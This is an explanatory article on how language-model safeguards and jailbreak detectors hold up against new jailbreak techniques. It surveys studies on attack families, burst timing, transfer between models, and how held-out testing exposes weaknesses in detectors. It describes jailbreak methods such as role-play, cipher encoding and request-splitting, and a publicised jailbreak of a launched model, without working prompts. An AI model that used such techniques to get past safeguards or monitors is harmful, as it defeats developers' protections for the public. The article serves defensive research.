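# How language-model safeguards hold up when new jailbreak techniques arrive in bursts

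## What is a jailbreak, and what stands in its way?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions but to refuse some, such as requests for malware or for help making a pathogen more dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to produce output its developer meant to block. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt noted in *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why jailbreaks work, that jailbreaks for the chatbot ChatGPT have circulated on social media since its first release.

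Developers have been patching ever since, and they don't claim that the work will end. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that gets past them, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). The proof gives attackers no method for finding that prompt, and knowing that one exists reveals little about how long the search will take. Vassilev's aim is for defenders to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can spend.

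Unfamiliar attacks are harder to stop because developers build safeguards largely from attacks they have already seen. Attackers keep finding new ones, possibly several within a short time.

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a jailbreak formally. It starts with a harmful request *P* that the model *M* refuses when asked plainly. The attacker applies a transformation *T* and sends the disguised prompt *T*(*P*), and the model returns the answer *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that *R* fulfils *P*. The judge has to compare *R* with *P* rather than *T*(*P*), because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. If a model answers a disguised question about explosives with instructions for a bath bomb, it has not refused, but the answer does not help the attacker. Wei and colleagues label such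 an outcome "unclear".

### One request, several layers

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a chatbot for working ransomware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes the safeguards such a request would meet.

The model itself will usually refuse this kind of request because of its safety training. That training doesn't remove the model's knowledge of ransomware, so a jailbreak can still extract it. The person tries again with the request placed inside a story, and the model begins to comply.

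A classifier is a separate system that reads requests, answers or the model's internal signals and blocks what it rates as harmful. An input classifier screens the request, and an output classifier screens the answer. In Astra, a fast classifier scans the messages of every conversation and checks only whether they involve biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If they do, the conversation goes to a slower model, trained to reason about safety, which assigns the answer to a category of threat and blocks it if the category is dangerous enough. Most conversations therefore skip the slower check. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. If these classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the answer pauses partway through until a further check either blocks it or lets it continue.

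Some safeguards remain if the answer still gets out. Offline monitoring looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, including jobs split into permissible-looking pieces across several sessions. OpenAI may send accounts that reach a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and can then restrict, suspend or ban them. Account controls also work in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company considers higher-risk, while vetted security researchers can apply for a looser one. Anthropic lists much the same safeguards for its own models: classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

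The layers add less protection when they miss the same attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same disguise works on every layer, one in ten gets through and the second and third layers add nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that they don't make the same errors. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations of Astra run without the production classifiers, so they test only one layer.

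### Techniques, variants and reach

Role-play and encoding are both techniques for disguising a request. A variant is one concrete prompt that uses one or more techniques. Xu and colleagues sort published attacks into seven classes by mechanism, including human-designed persuasion, gradual steering over many turns of conversation, and automated search in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts. The number of variants for a given harmful goal ranges from fewer than ten with some methods to more than a hundred with others. Blocking one variant may therefore do very little to stop the technique it uses.

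Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't have to start again with each new question. Testers disagree on how wide that range must be. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires the attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, grades the scope of cyber jailbreaks from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the top grade requires a technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. An attack could meet FAR.AI's threshold in cybersecurity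 and still fall short of the Forum's top grade, or the reverse, so counts of "universal jailbreaks" from different testers can't be added together.

"New" is also ambiguous. A technique can be one that nobody has used before, or it can be new only to a particular safeguard. FAR.AI built its tests from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and any of these could still be new to a system whose developer had never trained against it. Some people who find a jailbreak publish it and others keep it to themselves, as The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports, so a technique may be routine for a few attackers while no developer has seen it. A technique is novel to a safeguard if it is absent from the data on which the developer trained or tested that safeguard, however old the technique may be elsewhere.

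### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues proposed the two explanations that researchers still use for why a model that refuses a plain request would comply with the same request in disguise.

They call the first one competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can set them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. The model may then comply. Wei and colleagues argue that this conflict is built into safety training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of it, adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. In the version they discuss, the training objective also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour and includes a term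 for performance on the original training text, so safety is traded off against the older goals even during safety training.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a large and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can handle some inputs on which it was never taught to refuse. In the clearest case, GPT-4 could follow instructions written in a certain standard text encoding, and sometimes did so when the hidden request was harmful. Its greater capability made it vulnerable to a disguise that did not work on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow the encoded instructions.

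Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter can't flag a message it can't decode. Classifiers that read the model's own activations could in principle get around this, because they use what the model has already extracted from the message.

Wei and colleagues built attacks from each idea, tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and labelled the answers by hand. When they changed an attack to remove the conflict between objectives but kept its format, it lost most or all of its effect. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. Other techniques still worked on it. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of any of these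 models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

Later papers still use the two failure modes. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the report on a model of that name, scores systems separately on each, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them. But using the classification doesn't test whether it is correct. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis, says that the reasons for particular failures are still not well enough understood, and sets out to refine the account.

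Mismatched generalisation looks to me like the wrong thing to doubt first.

Mismatched generalization predicts that refusals will fail where a model's abilities extend beyond its safety data, and outsiders can check this. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports support for the prediction from combinations of familiar techniques, though it tested only 70 prompts on one open model. Competing objectives is harder to test, because almost any successful framing can be described afterward as a conflict between goals. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) offers such a conflict as a hypothesis for why fictional framing works, but it might equally work because the safety examples included little fiction.

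If the mismatched generalisation explanation is right, similar gaps should occur together. Safety data that lacks one encoding probably lacks several similar ones, so an attacker who finds one gap has a good idea of where to look for the next.

### Counting the errors

A safeguard can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and each error has its own rate. Suppose a tester makes 200 jailbreak attempts and 10 of them produce output the safeguard should have blocked. The attack success rate is 10/200, or 5%. If the safeguard also blocks 20 of the tester's 1,000 harmless requests, its false-positive rate is 2%. Judging a safeguard requires both rates, because a system that blocks every request has an attack success rate of 0%, but its false-positive rate of 100% makes it useless.

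A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent attacker learns from each refusal, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. OpenAI accounts for persistence in one of its tests by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every one of a fixed number of attempts. Xu and colleagues add that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and so need different fixes.

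### Four ways to prepare

Coverage is the share of future attacks on a model that will use techniques already in the developer's collection. Developers raise coverage by gathering known jailbreaks and training or testing against them, to try to prevent misses that someone could have foreseen.

In adversarial training, people or programs generate new attacks against the model as it learns, and the model is trained to resist them. This is meant to prevent the model from refusing only the wording it has seen and complying with new wording, which can happen when it memorises old prompts.

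A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose. Anthropic did this on a larger scale than before with its model Claude Fable 5. The margin catches harmful requests that would otherwise look just innocent enough to pass, but it also causes more false positives.

Rapid response means updating a safeguard soon after someone observes a new jailbreak technique. It comes too late to stop the first breach, but it prevents the same technique from working for later users.

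## Do new jailbreak techniques really arrive in bursts?

A developer who expects one new technique a month can plan differently from one who expects none for half a year and then six in a week. New jailbreaks clearly resemble one another, and many share parts. It is much less certain that they also arrive close together, because the public collections that both date jailbreaks and sort them into families seem to stop at the end of 2023.

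### Close in time or alike in kind

Jailbreak techniques cluster in time when several appear close together, with quiet stretches between these groups. They cluster in kind when they share a mechanism or component, regardless of when they appear. Twenty unrelated techniques that appear in one week cluster only in time. If all twenty were encodings and appeared evenly over two years, they would cluster only in kind.

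Techniques that arrive together strain the people who repair the safeguard, who have to reproduce and fix each one. If the techniques are similar, a safeguard that misses one will probably miss the others, but a fix for one may also stop the rest.

A common measure of clustering in time is the dispersion index, *D* = *s*²/*m*, where *m* is the mean number of new techniques per week and *s*² is the variance of the weekly counts. If techniques arrive independently at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so *D* is about 1. *D* is below 1 when arrivals are evenly spaced and above 1 when they are bunched.

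In an invented example, ten weeks have 0, 0, 0, 9, 8, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1 new techniques, for a total of 20 and a mean of 2. The squared deviations from the mean are 4 for each of the five empty weeks, 49 and 36 for the two busy weeks, and 1 for each of the three weeks with a single arrival, which add up to 108. Dividing by 9, one less than the number of weeks, gives a sample variance of 12, and dividing that by the mean gives an index of 6. With only ten weeks, the index varies by chance, but if techniques arrived independently, it would fall between roughly 0.3 and 2.1 95% of the time.

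We can't tell from a high index what caused it. The same ten numbers give 6 in any order, although two busy weeks in a row look more like one event than two busy weeks a month apart. If attackers work harder after each product launch, the index rises even though no discovery led to another. The index also depends on what counts as an arrival. Suppose one person finds a technique and others post sixteen rewordings of it within a fortnight. That is a burst of 17 if we count prompts, but a single arrival if we count techniques.

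### The jailbreaks of 2023

The best historical record is *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023). They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two open datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own tags. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only once, while 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

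Shen and colleagues then compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks and grouped those that could be turned into each other with relatively few character edits. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which they call "communities". About 91% of the groups held fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups spread through two accounts across two sources and lasted 42 days, while the 11 largest spread through 24 accounts across seven sources and lasted 208 days.

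A few groups of prompts were large and long-lasting, but most disappeared quickly. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and attract variants. Their tests support this only mildly. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the largest groups succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a sample from the smaller groups. Grouping prompts by wording is also a crude way to identify techniques, because a role-play jailbreak rewritten from scratch uses an old technique but may be put in a new group.

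A rough check on the dates of the 11 largest families doesn't show whether new techniques arrive in bursts. Eight of them first appeared in the nine weeks between 8 January and 11 March 2023, and the others followed in April, May and August. The monthly counts for 2023 are 2, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a dispersion index of about 1.7. Independent arrivals over twelve months would usually give an index between 0.3 and 2, so the clustering could be due to chance. The sample also favors early families, because one that began in October had little time to grow large before the collection ended.

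Observers also first see jailbreaks some time after they are discovered. Jailbreaks reached websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. If such a private group released its collection all at once, a developer watching public sites could easily mistake months of work for a sudden wave of discoveries.

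### Ten months of mostly simulated attacks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, asked whether a detector trained once keeps working as jailbreaks change. Their benchmark has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that users agreed to share in return for free chatbot access. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, after manual review removed roughly two thirds of the candidates, often because they served only one specific purpose. The other 3,000 come from a simulation.

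The simulation starts from JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site, with vote counts for 76 usable jailbreaks. They interpolated between snapshots to estimate each jailbreak's net votes *v* (upvotes minus downvotes) on each day. Then they drew ten jailbreaks a day. On average, half the draws represent novices, who pick a jailbreak with probability proportional to *v*. The rest represent experienced users, who follow trends and pick in proportion to *dv/dt*, how fast *v* is rising. Negative values count as zero. They then gave each jailbreak its own harmful request.

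The daily mix is therefore a guess at what people might have used, since nobody observed the real mix. It also can't show a burst in volume, because the simulation produces exactly ten jailbreaks every day. The variance and dispersion index of that count are both zero. Interpolating the votes also smooths over sudden jumps in popularity.

The simulated attacks also call for caution because Shen and colleagues say that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, when it held 79 jailbreaks. If they are right, much of the change in the simulated attacks after May comes from old jailbreaks gaining or losing popularity. Piet and colleagues date a jailbreak's arrival to the day its net votes peaked, which could be long after someone uploaded it.

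The detector, a small language model with three billion parameters, was fine-tuned on the first month of data and not updated after that. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With the threshold set to allow one false positive per thousand harmless queries, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and still caught 94.5% in the last month.

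Weekly retraining removed almost all of the decline. In one version, the researchers used correct human labels for every new query. In the other, called self-training, the previous week's detector labelled the new queries, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct. Both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate, so human labelling after the first month brought no measurable improvement.

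That result depends on training the first detector on enough data. When Piet and colleagues trained it on one week of data instead of a month, the self-trained version could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, about the same as the 95.5% caught by a detector that was never retrained. With human labels, the detector caught 99.8% on either schedule. Retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about, to save computation, made it slightly worse than the one that was never retrained.

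The benchmark also favours self-training because it repeats jailbreaks. It makes 3,000 draws from 76 jailbreaks, so each one appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request attached. Once the detector recognises the text surrounding the request, it can easily catch later prompts that reuse it. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, but attackers who reworded their prompts after a block would be harder to catch.

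Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks evolve gradually. This is weak evidence against bursts, because the benchmark covers only human-written universal jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and the drift charts average over 28 days, so a one-week burst would hardly show. They themselves expect self-training to fail if an entirely new technique suddenly appears.

The retrained detector was also tested on two kinds of automatically generated attack that the benchmark doesn't contain. Of the attacks that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. For anyone worried about bursts, these results matter more than the 99.7%. Self-training handled slow drift among familiar jailbreaks with little extra effort, but the detector still missed most of the new attacks.

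A second method, active monitoring, did better on those attacks. It tests what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others from different categories of harm and counts how many categories the new answers cover. A universal jailbreak should work for most of them. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful unseen attacks. On the ordinary benchmark it was less accurate than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It also can't start until the model has given a harmful answer.

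### Little to go on after 2023

Dated conversations exist for the years after 2023, but no public series seems to sort jailbreaks from those years by technique. The largest WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version includes only conversations without a toxicity flag, which presumably removes many jailbreaks. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period, and its main analysis stops before September 2024 to avoid most of what it treats as non-conversational activity. Anyone counting jailbreaks in the later months would first have to separate bursts of attacks from those spikes.

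One large study seems at first to contradict the idea of bursts. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) assembled 2.2 million conversations from six datasets and measured the complexity of a sample of about 104,000. In WildChat, the only dataset with dates over a long enough period, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic over time. The model's answers became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to a model update. They conclude that there is no escalating arms race, at least among ordinary users.

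But they count any conversation with a toxic user message and a toxic answer as a successful jailbreak, even if the user simply asked, without using any technique. They also don't track individual techniques, and a dozen could appear and disappear within a month without changing the average complexity of users' messages. Their finding is some evidence against steady escalation, but it has little bearing on whether techniques arrive in bursts.

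### Launches and updates

Because there is so little direct evidence of bursts, the argument for expecting them depends largely on what could cause them. The most obvious cause is a model launch, which gives many attackers the same new target on the same day.

Less than 48 hours after Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had got past its safeguards, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). Pliny described a combination of disguised characters, fictional and academic framing, and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. Pliny also runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together, so a launch can prompt many people to start working on jailbreaks at the same time.

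Anthropic rejected the claim. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson said that Fable 5 did not produce some of the published outputs, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The company added that nearly all language models have long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their own refusals, and that doing so leaves the separate classifiers intact. It also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had gotten genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

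Part of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. If Pliny talked Fable 5 out of refusals that Anthropic had trained into it, one layer failed, even if the classifiers held. The other part is factual, but neither outlet reports an independent test of whether the answers were dangerous. Anthropic was judging its own product, and Pliny had a reputation to maintain. The episode is weak evidence of a burst because it involves one claimant combining familiar techniques. News outlets also pay more attention in launch week than three months later, which makes claims look more concentrated than they are. The dispute predates the model's suspension later in June.

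Shen and colleagues found a subtler sign that attackers respond to changes in their target. The average length of jailbreak prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, the same months that OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. This is consistent with people reworking their prompts after an update, but the pattern rests on only three coincidences in one year and concerns the length of prompts rather than how many there were.

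The November update also shows how a fix might set off the next wave. Prompts from the largest families had succeeded 67% of the time on the June version of GPT-3.5, but only 10% of the time on the November version. The new safeguard was so blunt that the model refused even to add one and one when asked inside one of the blocked prompts. It was also easy to get around, since the best remaining prompt succeeded 48% of the time as written and up to 86% of the time with light rewording. When a patch breaks most of the popular jailbreaks at once, everyone who relied on them has a reason to look for replacements in the same week, and some will be easy to find.

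### New combinations of old parts

According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out FAR.AI's testing methodology, attackers usually build a jailbreak from several techniques. Some carry the harmful request, while others only strengthen the attack, for instance by giving the model a persona or appealing to a false authority.

Because components can be combined, one discovery can produce many new jailbreaks. Suppose attackers have 20 components that all work together. A twenty-first adds 20 new pairs and 190 new triples, for a total of 210 new combinations. Most may be useless, but a program can try them quickly.

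People combine techniques in practice. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators gave most of the jailbreak conversations more than one label, and role-play appeared in combination with other techniques 331 times. Jailbreaks by professional attackers also share mechanisms. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, government red-teamers and academic papers, and 19 of them rely on ciphers. It is striking that two thirds share one mechanism, since the researchers picked them to cover a range of realistic attacks. But because they were picked by hand, the proportion is weak evidence of how common ciphers are among attackers in general.

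### One discovery, many models

A jailbreak written for one model often works on others. The best prompts in Shen and colleagues' tests, most of them written for ChatGPT, succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% on the Chinese model ChatGLM. Those figures somewhat overstate the jailbreaks' effect, since the two models answered 53% and 60% of the same forbidden questions without a jailbreak.

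In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model will also work on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They then collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The mean of the ten scores is the jailbreak's strength on that model. They judged success by the highest of the ten scores, with a threshold of 0.5.

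They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded its internal activations four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found its neighbours, the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models count as similar if their sets of neighbours largely overlap.

Then they checked, for all 380 ordered pairs of models, whether a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They paired each prompt that succeeded on the target with each that failed, and measured how often the successful one had been stronger on the source. Guessing would give 0.5. No pair of highly similar models had a low score, although some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, prediction improved fairly steadily with similarity.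 The researchers chose to read activations at the depth that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look tidier than it is.

This correlation could arise because similar models had similar safety training and so have the same gaps. To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues made models more alike by training one, the student, to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the imitated model, and the same happened in the other two pairs. The student's training included none of the imitated model's safety data, so shared safety training can't easily explain the change.

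Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks work because safety training fails to generalise. Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit something deeper, and a later version of their paper, for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, states the claim in its title, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. Three pairs of fairly small models seem like weak evidence for such a general claim. The two explanations are also compatible, since models that represent text similarly could easily have the same gaps in their safety training. The experiments tested models without external classifiers, so they can't show how often a jailbreak would transfer between complete commercial systems.

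Transfer lets a jailbreak technique work on more models without adding to the number of techniques, so a single discovery can reach several developers in the same week. An observer counting breaches across the industry sees a burst, even though each developer sees only one new technique. A developer whose model resembles a competitor's can get some warning by testing its own model against every jailbreak published for the competitor's.

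## How can robustness be measured against attacks nobody has seen?

Testers can't try a jailbreak that doesn't exist yet, so they keep some known attacks out of the safeguard's training data and use them as stand-ins for future ones. How well these represent future attacks depends on whether testers leave out a few prompts, a whole family of attacks or everything after a certain date. In the hardest test, someone tries to break the finished safeguard directly, without relying on stand-ins.

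### A fixed set of attacks

The simplest test is to run a published list of jailbreaks against a safeguard and count how many get through. Developers can all use the same list, which makes their results comparable. But a public list may end up in their training data, so testers can't be sure that any of its prompts are unseen.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some of the models had trained on the public benchmarks.

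I'd be careful with the 57-point gap.

At least 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, which a guardrail should let through, while 135 of the 145 new prompts called for a refusal. Young also framed many of the new prompts as business or research requests, which may be harder to recognise as harmful. A model that misses most attacks of both kinds has a small gap, so a small gap doesn't prove that a guardrail is good. A fixed set can check that an old jailbreak hasn't started working again, but it can't show how a safeguard will handle new ones.

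### A random split

Researchers who train their own detector usually pool their examples, train on a random part and test on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the pool into five parts and train five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. The test prompts are "unseen" only in the sense that the detector never trained on those exact prompts. If the pool contains one jailbreak with 40 different harmful requests attached, about 32 of the 40 prompts are in the training data each time, and the other 8 or so test the detector on jailbreak text it has already trained on.

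*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on AI agents, treats a score from a random split as a measure of how well the detector fits the dataset, not how well it generalises. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, shows how widely the two can differ. Under a random split, two detectors each caught practically 100% of attacks. When the researchers removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and tested on that type, one detector caught 76% on average and the other 40%.

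### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how far random splits inflate the scores of detectors for malicious prompts. Its benchmark draws about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions for an AI agent in an email or other material it reads. The harmless ones range from general knowledge questions to business emails.

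Fomin's main detectors are linear probes. Each probe computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations at the end of the user's message to score how likely the prompt is to be malicious. Fomin trained probes on four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and tested them with five-fold cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out. In each round of leave-one-dataset-out, the probe is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 rounds, one per dataset.

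The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In cross-validation, the AUC was above 0.99 on all four models. When whole datasets were held out of training, it fell to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.845 and 0.829 on two smaller Qwen models. On Llama, the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%.

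The AUC may somewhat exaggerate the loss, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scales can differ. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, in some cases by a lot. These are the results for the Llama probe on the six datasets that come with their own test prompts:

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset absent from training |
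|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (instruction overrides, harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation, harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

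The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the differences are approximate. It is also hard to predict which dataset a probe will do poorly on. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one set of prompt injections outside its training data, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

The Enron emails are all harmless, so the drop in accuracy on them reflects a rise in false positives, from 0.8% to 17.4%. Unfamiliar harmless requests can therefore cause as much trouble as unfamiliar attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found the same problem with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, that threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless requests, depending on the language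 model.

### Shortcuts in the benchmark

Fomin suspected that the probes had partly learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises a prompt's source can often classify it correctly without detecting an attack. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time from features of the model's activations. Dataset recognition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

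Fomin looked for individual shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as many features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally stands for one concept. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset *i* is left out. Fomin defines the feature's retention as the lowest value of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾/*w*ⱼ over all datasets. A feature whose weight drops from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.03, so nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset.

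Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share from 14% to 56%. Some shortcuts are hard to spot by other means. Six of the 14 on Llama were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack until the relevant dataset was left out.

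Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, and they changed accuracy on held-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The signals for "this comes from dataset X" and "this is malicious" therefore seem to overlap, and removing one damages the other. The gap is well established, at least for these datasets, but its cause is uncertain.

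### Holding out a kind of attack

Leaving one dataset out of training tests a detector on a new source of prompts, but those prompts may all use old techniques. A closer test of novel techniques is to leave out every example of one kind of attack. When Fomin held out all the plain harmful requests, accuracy on them was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when only one of the two datasets of such requests was held out at a time. Accuracy on jailbreaks barely changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%, but the probe probably still trained on some jailbreaks, because the jailbreak category covered only two datasets and several of the mixed datasets also contain them.

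Holding out an attack family doesn't always lower a detector's score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector still caught an average of 99.98% of the missing family's attacks, with no false positives. The detector may have learned something general, or the four families may be much alike, since they all have the same goal. The more the missing family resembles the others, the easier the test is.

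Testers also disagree about what counts as one kind of attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as one attack method used on one model, so an old method used on a different model counts as unseen. The paper's monitor follows a stream of attack prompts and, for each known source, calculates how unusual the last ten prompts would be if they had come from that source. It raises an alarm if even the closest source is a poor match three times in a row. In streams that switched to a held-out source, the monitor detected 45.8% of the unseen sources, and a version that used the stream's whole history detected 64.8%.

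This approach suits bursts, since many prompts from one new source give the monitor more evidence than one would. But the theory behind it assumes that attacks from one source arrive in an unbroken run, while a public chatbot receives many people's prompts at once.

### Replay in order of time

In a replay, testers train a safeguard on data from before a certain date and test it on data from after that date. This is closest to what a safeguard faces in use, and Piet and colleagues used it to show that their detector missed more jailbreaks as time went on. However, a replay counts every later prompt as unseen, even though some may use old techniques.

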